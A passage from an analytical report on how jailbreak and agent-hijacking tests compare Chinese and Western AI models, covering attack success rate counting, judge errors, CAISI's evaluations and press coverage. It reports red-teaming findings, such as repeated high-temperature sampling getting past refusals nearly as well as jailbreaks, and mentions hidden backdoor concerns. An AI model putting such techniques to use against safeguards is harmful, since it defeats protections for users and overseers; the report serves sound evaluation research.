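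Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose its own products as the baseline. "Other frontier models" is a broad phrase for a comparison with Claude. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. The contrast would probably have been smaller if Anthropic had included those two models. An important difference would have remained, because Google and xAI can repair their models but nobody can recall GLM-5.3.

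The frontier argument applies to developers in any country, but GLM-5.2 probably had no open-weight equal at release, so CAISI had no comparable American open-weight model to treat the same way. A fair test of CAISI's consistency will come when an American company publishes weights at that level.

Serious harm does not always require a frontier model. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Testing only models near the frontier might miss a cheaper one that criminals already use.

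### Which baseline answers which question

Much of the argument over fair baselines arises because people use one comparison to answer several questions. A company choosing a chatbot, a researcher studying refusal training and an official worried about cyberattacks each need a different comparison.

| Question | Suitable baseline | Filters |
|---|---|---|
| Which product is safer to use? | The other products the buyer could choose, open or closed | As the buyer would receive them |
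| Whose developers train refusals better? | Models of similar ability, size and release date, including Western open-weight ones | Off for every model |
| What risk does a new release add? | The most capable models people can already download, and closed models of equal ability | None on downloaded models; on for closed services |

CAISI's set-up suits a company deciding whether to host GLM-5.2 itself or pay for Claude. A company planning to use Z.ai's own service would need results from that service. Cisco's tests of open-weight models come closer than CAISI's to answering the question about training, although Cisco didn't match the models for size or age.

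To judge the risk of releasing a model, testers also need to measure its abilities, which developers can reduce beforehand. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

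## How attack success is counted

Two testers can attack the same models, use the same baseline and still publish very different attack success rates (ASRs) because they count successes differently. The number of tries, the choice of jailbreaks and the judge can each change the rate by tens of percentage points.

### The number of tries

Suppose a tester has n harmful requests and collects up to K responses to each one. Let J(i, t) equal 1 if the judge counts response t to request i as a success, and 0 if it doesn't. In this notation, the definition that Nguyen and colleagues give is:

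ASR = (1/n) × Σᵢ max[J(i, 1), …, J(i, K)]

The maximum equals 1 if any of the K responses succeeded, so the ASR is the share of requests for which the tester got at least one success. A model that refuses a request 99 times and complies once has failed on that request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the name "attack success rate" misleading because the rate counts the attacker's goals rather than individual attacks.

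Extra attempts raise the attack success rate even if the model is no weaker. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all K attempts fail is (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.01, that chance rises from 1% for one attempt to about 60% for ninety.

| Tries per request | Model that fails 1% of tries | Model that fails 5% of tries | Model that fails 30% of tries |
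|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 30% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 97% |
| 90 | 60% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 392 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Real attacks don't follow the formula exactly, because some requests are easier than others and an attacking program may learn from its failures. But experiments clearly show the effect of repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 with no jailbreak. When they took one answer per request, none of their three judges counted any successes. When they took 100, even the strictest judge counted successes on half the requests, and a rough manual check put the figure at 42%.

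Chouldechova and colleagues found the same thing with 160 other requests. An earlier study had reported that Llama 2 complied with 31% of them when asked once. Chouldechova and colleagues made each request 50 times at a very high temperature, which makes the answers more random, and the model complied at least once with 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the earlier study had reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but asking repeatedly seems to have worked nearly as well as a sophisticated attack.

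They also criticise a published comparison in which a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an established one on 31%, because the new attack had 392 tries at each request and the established one had only one. It would be the same mistake to compare Cisco's 100% for R1 with another laboratory's single-try result for Llama.

### Any jailbreak or the best one

A tester with 30 jailbreaks can count a request as successful if any of them works on it, or report only the results of the one jailbreak that works on the most requests. Suppose that, out of 30 requests, jailbreak A works on requests 1 to 12, jailbreak B works on requests 13 to 21, and the others never work. The ASR is 40% for the best single jailbreak and 70% if any jailbreak counts. The rate for any jailbreak can never be lower than the rate for the best one.

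In its tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI used the single most effective jailbreak for each model. A business can use this result to estimate how well the model would resist attacks if that jailbreak spread online. A patient attacker would try all 30 jailbreaks, so the rate at which at least one succeeds better describes that threat.

Reporting only the most successful of many jailbreaks can overstate its success rate, because the top result may be partly luck. If 30 jailbreaks each had a true success rate of 10% and their results were independent, the best of them would more likely than not succeed on at least seven of 30 requests, or 23%. CAISI avoided this problem in the hijacking test by using a separate set of examples, but it doesn't mention doing so in its description of the jailbreak test. Any inflation would have made GLM-5.2 look easier to jailbreak, but the model still refused most of the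 cyber requests.

NIST attributes DeepSeek's 94% attack success rate in 2025 to "a common jailbreaking technique", whereas GLM-5.2's result reflects the most effective of 30 techniques. The count was therefore more lenient for DeepSeek, so extra tries can't explain why it looked worse. The requests also differed, so the gap between the two results isn't an exact measure of improvement.

### How certain Cisco's figures are

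Cisco gave no margins of error for its January 2025 test, but they follow from the counts.

| Model | Successes out of 50 | 95% exact interval for the ASR | p-value against R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 | 93% to 100% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 | 86% to 99.5% | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 73% to 94% | 0.01 |
| o1-preview | 13 | 15% to 40% | less than 0.000001 |

The interval is the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well. R1's interval starts at about 93% because a model that complied with 93% of such requests would still comply with 50 in a row about one time in forty.

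The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which gives the chance of a gap at least this large if two models were equally vulnerable. Llama resisted only two requests and R1 resisted none. If each of those two had been equally likely to be resisted by either model, the same model would have resisted both about half the time, so the test doesn't show a difference between R1 and Llama. A test that accounts for both models facing the same 50 requests gives the same result.

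R1 was clearly easier to jailbreak than o1-preview, and probably easier than GPT-4o. So Cisco had good evidence that R1 was easier to jailbreak than most of the models it compared, but not that it was easier to jailbreak than the other open-weight model.

Llama might still have been ten points better than R1, since a test of 50 requests would often miss a difference of that size. If the success rates had stayed at 100% and 96%, about 150 requests per model would have made chance an unlikely explanation for the gap. The test cost so little that Cisco could easily have afforded that many.

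These calculations account for chance in the choice of requests, but not for mistakes by the judge or the possibility that another attack would have produced a different ranking.

### When nearly every model fails

Even with 150 requests, a customer would not have learned much about how R1 and Llama differ, because Cisco's attack was too strong. In the table above, one model fails on 5% of tries and another on 30%. Their ASRs differ by 57 points after ten tries, but by only about one point after ninety, because both are then close to 100%.

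The same problem affects FAR.AI's finding that jailbreaks of DeepSeek V4 Pro worked 98 to 100% of the time. The finding shows that the model is weak, but a model that took ten times as many attempts to jailbreak could have got the same score. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably. Cost has no upper limit, so it can distinguish between models that all fail eventually.

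A test that every model passes cannot rank them. For the hijacking attacks that its automated system devised, CAISI plotted the success rate of the best attack found so far against the number of attacks tried, and repeated the search five times. The curve shows how quickly the success rate rises for each model as more attacks are tried, which a single attack success rate (ASR) does not show.

### Two conditions for comparing rates

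Chouldechova and colleagues, who all work for Microsoft, set two conditions that, if both are met, make it reasonable to infer from two models' attack success rates (ASRs) that one model is safer than the other.

One condition for comparing two attack success rates is called conceptual coherence, which means that the rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. Doctors wouldn't call a drug better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on another drug. Comparing a rate from 392 tries with a rate from one try is the same kind of error, and a larger sample would not fix it.

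The other condition is measurement validity, which means that each rate must accurately measure what the tester says it measures. This can fail when the requests aren't harmful. The earlier study of 17 jailbreaks included a request to explain how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the study's ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven, and clearly not in two, so a model that answers all ten is not necessarily dangerous.

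Cisco's January test meets the first condition fairly well for R1 and Llama, since both faced the same requests and the same attack program. But Cisco didn't publish how many tries the program made on each model, and nobody outside Cisco can check the models' answers. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that testers publish both the number of tries and the answers.

### How the judge changes the result

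An attack success rate can also be invalid because of the judge. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on three open-weight models. The translation attack scored 96.0% when judged by a keyword rule, 2.7% when judged by a language model, Qwen3-30B, and 62.7% when judged by a classifier trained on human preferences.

Translation ranked as the most successful of the eight attacks under the keyword rule and the classifier, but as the least successful under Qwen3-30B. The researchers reviewed 50 answers and found that in 31 of them Vicuna had only translated the request back.

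For an attack that presents the request as science fiction, the classifier counted no successes and Qwen3-30B counted 56 out of 150, so Qwen3-30B is not simply the stricter judge. The two judges either apply different criteria for success or make different mistakes, and nobody has checked their answers against an independent standard.

One of the three models was Chinese, so the results also show how much the choice of judge can change an apparent gap between countries' models. The averages below are calculated from the paper's results for all eight attacks.

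| Judge | Llama 2-7B (Meta) | Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3 minus Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 45% | 74% | 87% | 29 points |
| Trained classifier | 15% | 18% | 28% | 3 points |
| Qwen3-30B | 10% | 23% | 47% | 13 points |

The models rank in the same order under every judge, but a journalist could describe the Chinese model as far worse than the American one or as almost identical, depending on which judge's results they used. The gap itself means little, because these are small models, Qwen3 is much newer than Llama 2, and the researchers don't claim that any of the differences are statistically significant.

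Sometimes changing the judge changes which model looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier jailbreak study that scored attacks on two Anthropic models with two different judges. With a fixed rule as judge, attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 24% of the time and against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40% of the time. With ChatGPT as judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which made Sonnet look safer than Haiku.

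A simple formula explains how this happens. Let α be the true success rate, h the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the tester will report:

Reported ASR = h × α + f × (1 − α)

If h and f are the same for every model, a model with a higher true rate will still get a higher reported rate, provided the judge does better than guessing. If they differ by model, reported rates can differ even when the true rates are equal. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that attackers beat exactly half the time, and a judge that classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. The reported rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply that the judge recognised 76% of real successes (h) and counted 16% of failures as successes (f) for one model, against 90% and 30% for the other. Checking only the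 judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this difference.

A judge's errors add up over repeated tries. A judge that wrongly marks 1% of failed attacks as successful will count about 40% of requests as successes after 50 tries each, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. A tester who validates the judge on single answers can miss this.

These errors could easily account for the four-point gap between R1 and Llama. They can't plausibly account for CAISI's 94% for DeepSeek's model and 8% for the American ones, because no competent judge would make enough mistakes. If the models had all really complied with half of the requests, the judge would have had to miss at least 84% of the American models' harmful answers and wrongly count at least 88% of DeepSeek's harmless answers as harmful.

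### When the attack decides which model looks worse

Even with a perfect judge, the measured success rate would depend on the choice of attack. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares five small DeepSeek models with four OpenAI models on HarmBench requests, both asked plainly and with seven kinds of attack. The table gives some of the results for the largest DeepSeek model and the newest OpenAI model tested.

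| Type of request | DeepSeek 32B | GPT-4 Turbo | DeepSeek minus GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 40.0% | 9.7% | +30.3 points |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 41.2% | 2.6% | +38.6 points |
| Persuasion | 19.4% | 11.6% | +7.8 points |
| TAP-T, an automated attack | 52.8% | 57.7% | −4.9 points |

DeepSeek also did worse on the other four attacks, by 14 to 23 points. Testing with only TAP-T would have made OpenAI's model look weaker than DeepSeek's, while testing with only direct requests would have made it look four times as safe.

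The five-point gap on TAP-T is probably not due to chance, though it could be with only a few hundred requests. The attack succeeded less often against all five DeepSeek models, at rates from 37% to 53%, than against GPT-4 Turbo. These rates may still make DeepSeek's models look safer than they are, because a small model can fail to write a harmful answer for lack of ability.

Attack success also depends on the subject of the request. When asked to reproduce copyrighted text, the four larger DeepSeek models never did so, but an older version of GPT-4 did 11% of the time. DeepSeek's models may have had stronger safeguards, but a small model is also less likely to have memorised a song or a book. Wu and colleagues report that no DeepSeek model complied with chemical and biological requests, but elsewhere they describe a DeepSeek model producing a detailed plan for a chemical synthesis.

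OpenAI released these GPT models in 2023, and the DeepSeek models are compressed versions of much larger ones, so the study doesn't show which company's current models are safer. It is useful as a lesson in method, and recent models show the same pattern. In Conley and Chang's tests, for instance, GPT-5.4 did better than Amazon's Nova 2 Lite on single prompts but worse in longer conversations. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that developers' safety documents and corporate buyers' reviews use single-turn tests, which would favour GPT-5.4.

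### Ratios and differences

A tester can state the gap between two attack success rates in several ways, such as a ratio or a difference. NIST's jailbreak rates of 94% and 8% give a ratio of about 12 and a difference of 86 percentage points. NIST's "12 times more likely" refers to agent hijacking, and the similar jailbreak ratio is a coincidence.

The ratio and the percentage-point difference are both correct, but the ratio is much more sensitive to small changes when the lower rate is near zero. If the American models had complied with 1% of requests instead of 8%, the ratio would have risen from about 12 to 94, while the difference would have grown only from 86 to 93 points. The ratio grows without limit as the lower rate approaches zero, and it is undefined at zero. In the public hijacking competition, attackers succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Claude Opus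 4.5, but the rates were 8.5% and 0.5%, a difference of 8 points.

Low rates are also hard to measure precisely. If attacks succeeded on 8% of 50 requests, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 19%, so a 94% rate could be anywhere from 5 to over 40 times as high. For the same evaluation, Ticong gives ranges of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for American models. Those ranges allow ratios from 8 to 20, but differences only from 83 to 95 percentage points.

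A ratio also changes if the tester counts refusals instead of successful attacks. Attacks succeeded 94% of the time on DeepSeek and 8% on the American models, a ratio of about 12. The corresponding refusal rates are 6% and 92%, a ratio of about 15. In Cisco's test, R1 and Llama differ by four percentage points under either count. Attacks on R1 succeeded 1.04 times as often as attacks on Llama, but Llama resisted two requests and R1 resisted none, so the ratio of refusals is not finite.

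The ratio of two models' failure rates can show how many more attempts an attacker needs against one than the other. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs on average about one attempt to beat a model that fails 94% of the time and about twelve to beat one that fails 8% of the time. That matters if each attempt costs money or risks getting the attacker's account closed. But if the second model fails on the same 8% of requests every time, retrying doesn't help, and the difference between the two rates is more useful to a customer. Readers can calculate either figure if both rates are published.

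MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, measures how often a model gives safe answers with and without jailbreaks, using the same judge for both, and reports how far the rate falls. The drop shows the effect of the jailbreaks, but an unsafe model can have a small drop if it already answers most harmful requests without them.

### Whether these faults favour one country

Most of these faults affect Chinese and Western models alike. More tries raise the ASR of both Llama and DeepSeek, and a small sample is as likely to make one look safer as the other. Such faults make individual rankings unreliable, but they don't make Chinese models look worse unless something also differs between the models.

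The judges that decide whether an attack succeeded could be one cause of differences in models' measured attack success. Chouldechova and colleagues write that researchers rarely report a judge's accuracy separately for each model. In the clearest case they cite, two judges often mistook a distinctive kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1, an American model, for a harmful one. Language models also tend to rate their own answers too highly. Cisco used an OpenAI model to judge OpenAI's gpt-oss alongside Qwen and DeepSeek, but it isn't obvious which way that would bias the result, because a judge that rates an answer highly may be more likely to call the attack successful.

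The choice of requests could bias the results more systematically. The study with the questionable political requests took its categories from the usage policies of five American companies. Moonshot and Z.ai had no particular reason to train their models to follow OpenAI's rules on political campaigning, so such a list could make those models look less safe than they are. This bias wouldn't affect results for requests about malware or nerve agents, which make up much of the evidence against Chinese models.

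Test conditions can also differ, as they did when CAISI left filters on for American models and ran Chinese ones without them. Wording can differ too. A tester who describes Chinese models' failures with ratios and Western models' failures with differences would mislead readers even if every number were correct.

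## Whether Chinese models are tested more often

Nobody appears to have published a complete count of safety tests by the developer's country, and any total would depend on whether it counted studies, models tested or individual prompts. For example, researchers led by China Telecom tried 3,520 prompts on each of 29 models, which could count as one test, 29 tests or about 100,000.

Cisco's three studies are a small sample from a single tester. They covered 4 Chinese models and 25 Western ones, counting different settings of a model separately. Among open-weight models alone, they covered 4 Chinese and 6 Western, so Cisco tested more Western models either way. But only its DeepSeek R1 study focused on a single model, and other writers repeated the result. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes Cisco's test and adds that criminals are 11 times as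 likely to exploit DeepSeek as other models, a figure it credits only to "further research". Articles like this make DeepSeek's failures better known without adding a test.

A company can test whatever interests its customers. CAISI works under written instructions, so outsiders can check whether those instructions single out Chinese models.

### What the AI Action Plan asks of CAISI

The U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) singles out Chinese models, but less broadly than NIST suggested when it announced the DeepSeek evaluation. NIST wrote that the plan directs CAISI to research Chinese frontier models and publish evaluations of them. Under the plan, CAISI should publish such evaluations "as appropriate", and that sentence lists only two subjects, censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. That instruction did not require CAISI to test jailbreaks.

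According to MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*, the plan also gave CAISI the job of examining the national security risks of the most powerful AI systems, which would include American ones. By October 2026 the administration had renamed CAISI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks under its new name. These include testing commercial models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and making voluntary testing agreements with developers. For the task of looking for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour, the list mentions only adversaries' systems.

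The same list directs the centre to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and to ensure American dominance of international standards. An agency with those duties has little incentive to publish an unfavourable evaluation of Llama or gpt-oss. The Action Plan also calls for leading American open models and a supportive environment for them. It thus directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models while other agencies encourage companies to adopt open-weight ones.

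### CAISI's published evaluations

Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI published five evaluations of Chinese models.

| Published | Model | What CAISI measured | Safeguards tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Ability, cost, adoption, censorship, hijacking, jailbreaks | Yes |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Ability, censorship, adoption | No |
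| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ability, cost | No |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Ability, hijacking, jailbreaks, refusals | Yes |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | Cyber ability | One observation, no refusal rate |

Only the evaluations of DeepSeek's 2025 models and GLM-5.2 measured how often a model refused harmful requests or how often jailbreaks worked. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points it tested in Chinese, and 7% in English. It also found that Kimi had less than 5% as many downloads as gpt-oss in the first month. It did not report whether Kimi would help someone plan a cyberattack.

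The V4 Pro evaluation was even narrower. CAISI (2026) reported on ability and cost but left out even censorship, the subject the Action Plan names. CAISI already had the weights running on its own servers, so a basic jailbreak test would probably have taken little extra work. FAR.AI published its jailbreaks of the same model ten days later. CAISI did test V4's safeguards by July, but only as a comparison for GLM-5.2.

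CAISI seems to have chosen models to test by how capable they were. It called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable model from a Chinese developer at the time of its release, and V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI (2026) then judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model from any country, and a week later UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on their cyber tests. This looks like a programme for tracking a rival's progress, with safety tests sometimes added, because a search for unsafe models would have started by testing whether they refuse harmful requests.

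Choosing models by ability also meant that none of the five evaluations had a model from Alibaba's Qwen family as its main subject, although Qwen is the most downloaded family on Hugging Face. One Qwen model appears as a comparison in the censorship chart for Kimi K2 Thinking.

Limited funding may partly explain why there were only five evaluations in ten months. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. MeriTalk reports that NIST asked private companies whether they could host open-weight models for CAISI to test. With so few resources, CAISI can't test every important model, so which ones it chooses matters more than it would for a larger centre.

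### The halt in publication

Political orders also limited what CAISI published. In June 2026, administration officials told it to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which cites unnamed people familiar with the matter. Testing continued inside the government.

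The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports nevertheless appeared in July, and the dates alone don't show why. Both concern Chinese models, so officials may have made an exception for foreign ones. Alternatively, they may have lifted the order for a few weeks, or Britain's involvement in the Kimi K3 report may have made that report harder to withhold.

The centre seems to have stopped publishing reports on any developer's models after July. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre no longer published its research, and that members of Congress had begun asking in August why its safety reports had ceased. In late November, NIST's page of the centre's news still showed the GLM-5.2 assessment, but this is limited evidence that the reports stopped, because the page omits the later Kimi K3 report.

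CAISI has probably tested at least one Chinese model since then. The Straits Times cited a NIST estimate of how far GLM-5.3 trailed American systems, and The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) dates that model's launch to August. But the estimate concerns ability, and neither GLM-5.3 nor Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba previewed in July as the most powerful model in its series, appears to have a published CAISI safeguard test. The apparent lack of published safeguard tests for two of the strongest Chinese models counts against the claim that the American government constantly publishes warnings about Chinese models.

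### American models and private testing

CAISI's private work looks very different. AI Law Wiki's *CAISI Agreements Expand to Google, Microsoft, xAI* (2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. CAISI had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024, and on 5 May it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (2026) calls the new agreements a striking turn for an administration that had promised light regulation. Hindustan Times reports that White House officials then told CAISI to take the announcement down.

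CAISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it, so most of the 40 evaluations were probably of American models. Very few led to a public report. By May 2026, CAISI had published its first three evaluations of Chinese models. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, had published the results of two pre-release tests it ran with the British institute, according to NIST's list of announcements.

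CAISI has probably tested American models more often than Chinese ones, but every evaluation it has published with a model's name in the title concerns a Chinese model. Those reports name American models only as comparisons. People on each side of the dispute can cite one of these points and leave out the other. CAISI has published even less about American open-weight models. Gpt-oss appears in the DeepSeek evaluation and in the ability results for Kimi K2 Thinking, but CAISI has published no evaluation devoted to it, or to Llama, Gemma or Nemotron.

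*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI's post on the public hijacking competition, reports that participants hijacked all 13 models at least once and that the models differed sharply, but not which did best or worst. It does mention CAISI's earlier finding that DeepSeek's models were more vulnerable than leading American ones. In the competition, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than every Chinese model. CAISI wasn't hiding this, since its staff helped write the paper that named all the models. But someone who read only the post would learn the name of just one weak developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek.

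Private scrutiny can still be strict. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before it went offline. A critical report on GLM-5.2 can't restrict access in the same way, because the weights are already on other people's computers. Transformer adds that CAISI's tests had little influence on the decision about Anthropic, so although the episode shows that the government was willing to act against an American developer, it doesn't show that safety results were the reason.

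When test results stay private, the public can't use them to compare models. A business choosing between Grok and GLM-5.2 can read CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2, but for Grok it has only what xAI and independent testers publish. Outsiders can't easily examine the testing process either. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

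### What becomes public about American models

Leading American developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks, and let some outsiders test models before release. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. The public therefore learns from the companies about some weaknesses that a government institute has found in American models.

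A system card is a weaker check than an independent report, because the developer writes it and chooses what to include. According to the Associated Press, the private evaluation firms that OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted have a similar weakness, because the two companies can limit what these firms see or stop using them.

UK AISI's published work on Chinese models has mostly concerned their abilities. In *Import AI 465*, Clark quotes the institute calling its study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro its "first public analysis" of how far leading open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber ability. The study put the open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Clark reports no refusal rates from it. Britain has helped to publicise specific weaknesses in American models' safeguards, while its main public finding about Chinese safeguards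 is the remark on Kimi K3, and the pattern at CAISI is nearly the reverse.

Some of the imbalance in public reports may come from how testers disclose flaws rather than from the developer's country. If other testers follow Struppek and colleagues in reporting patchable flaws to the developer, many flaws in closed models will reach only the developer, while flaws in open-weight models will become public. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so their names would appear more often even if every tester ignored nationality. This explanation also predicts public reports about Llama and gpt-oss, and Cisco's study of eight models is one example. It can't explain CAISI's lack of an evaluation devoted to an American open-weight model, which has nothing to do with patching.

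Testing many models at once avoids most of these problems. The American company Scale AI worked with CAISI to build DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could have both legitimate and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have harmful uses. FedScoop gives this result for the models as a group, so it doesn't show which developer did worst. A published ranking would be fairer than another report on a single country's model, since every developer would have faced the same questions.

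### Whether missing safety reports attract testers

Supporters of outside testing argue that it should make up for what developers leave out. If testers did this, they would give the most attention to the models with the least safety documentation. The table compares what some developers reported with the models CAISI chose to test.

| Model | Developer's own safety information | Subject of a CAISI evaluation? |
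|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 12-page safety report, published after release | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | None in the technical report | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | No results on safeguards or agent security | Yes |
| GLM-4.5 | Results on safety benchmarks | No |
| Qwen3 | None in the technical report | No |
| Mistral Large-2 | None in the technical report | No |
| Llama 3.3 | Description of steps against malicious fine-tuning | No |

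Z.ai fits the argument best. CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released without safeguard results, but not GLM-4.5, which it released with some. However, GLM-5.2 was also much closer to the frontier, which would be enough to explain CAISI's interest. Alibaba and Mistral do not fit the argument. Their technical reports left out safety, as DeepSeek's did, but none of CAISI's published evaluations focuses mainly on a model from either company.

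The published evaluations from CAISI all cover Chinese models at or near the top of the Chinese field, so CAISI selected models by country and then by ability. A missing safety report may have strengthened the case for testing GLM-5.2, but it didn't lead CAISI to publish an evaluation of Mistral.

Other kinds of disclosure are no substitute for safety results. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from CRFM, a research centre at Stanford University, gives DeepSeek credit on 4 of its first 15 indicators, which cover training data. DeepSeek got credit for describing its synthetic data and how it filters data, but not for naming its main public sources. A company could get credit on all 15 and still release a model that helps with any crime.

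Companies and academics seem to choose which models to test by a different rule from CAISI's. Cisco's largest study of named models covered 15 closed models from American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, whose system cards are among the most detailed available. Cisco would have had little reason to test these models if it had been looking for developers that report nothing. It probably tested them because so many businesses use them, which would also explain its interest in R1 in January 2025.

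Congress is paying attention to Chinese models explicitly because of where they come from. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on 20 November about open-weight models from China, which its chairmen compare with Huawei's telephone equipment. One finding that helps explain the focus is that American companies already use these models widely and have no American open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance. Another finding, which is harder to test, is that Chinese models may behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Hidden behaviour is a reasonable concern about any model, since jailbreak tests aren't designed to find backdoors. But if the committee applies this reasoning only to Chinese models, it scrutinises them more strictly, because a good safety result can never clear them, while an American model with the same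 result would face no further questions.

### Which capable developers get little attention

DeepSeek has had far more attention than Alibaba, though its models were often less widely downloaded than Alibaba's Qwen models. Independent testers have covered many older and smaller Qwen models, but CAISI has published nothing devoted to Qwen, and none of the comparisons of open-weight models described earlier includes Qwen3.8-Max.

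Meta may be the clearest example of a leading American developer with no published CAISI evaluation. The Korea Times reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world for ability in July and had fallen to ninth by mid-September, behind newer models from companies that include Meta. By then, two governments had jointly evaluated Kimi K3. CAISI has published no evaluation of Meta's models, and AI Law Wiki does not include Meta among the five companies it lists as having testing agreements. Meta may have signed an agreement since May or given the government access in some other way.

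Google and xAI also had less government testing than their models' ability would suggest, at least until May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with CAISI or its predecessor for nearly two years by the time Google and xAI signed agreements. In Cisco's tests of longer conversations, Google's and xAI's models failed far more often than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. CAISI's closest partners were therefore the American developers whose models had the strongest safeguards in those tests, while the results that most needed further checking came from companies that joined later.

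## How the press and policy papers reported the results

Most people who hear about a safety test do so through a news article or policy paper, and few check the original. Two Cisco studies allow a comparison of the coverage. A Chinese model, DeepSeek R1, had the highest attack success rate (ASR) in the January 2025 study, and a French model, Mistral Large-2, had the highest in the November 2025 study. If journalists are harsher on Chinese models, their articles about the two studies should differ.

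### How journalists covered the two Cisco studies

R1's 100% looks much less unusual beside Llama's 96% and GPT-4o's 86%, so it matters which January articles gave those figures. ITPro gave both, while Tangermann in Futurism and Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers* gave Llama's. Gizmodo also called R1 the least secure mainstream model tested this way, though R1 did worse than Llama on only two of the 50 requests. TechRadar called Llama's result "equally alarming" but attributed GPT-4o's 86% to "GPT 1.5 Pro", apparently a blend of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

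Other journalists left these figures out. Dyos's (2025) Fortune article, *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, compared R1 only with o1-preview, which had the lowest attack success rate of the five American models, at 26% against an average of about 62%. SecurityWeek gave a range of 36% to 96% for the remaining models without giving each model's rate. Tom's Guide's *Cisco study shows DeepSeek is very susceptible to attacks* gave no figures for other models. Cisco's post made these omissions easy, because its text compared R1 only with o1 and put the other results in a chart.

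In November, the results closest to Mistral's 92.78% were Llama's 87.02% and Qwen's 86.18%. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* and ITPro's *Some of the most popular open weight AI models show ‘profound susceptibility’* gave only the highest and lowest rates, Mistral's and Gemma's. Help Net Security's *How attackers use patience to push past AI guardrails* reported that "one model type" had reached 92.78%, without naming it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Multi-Turn Attacks Expose Weaknesses in Open-Weight LLM Models* also named no model.

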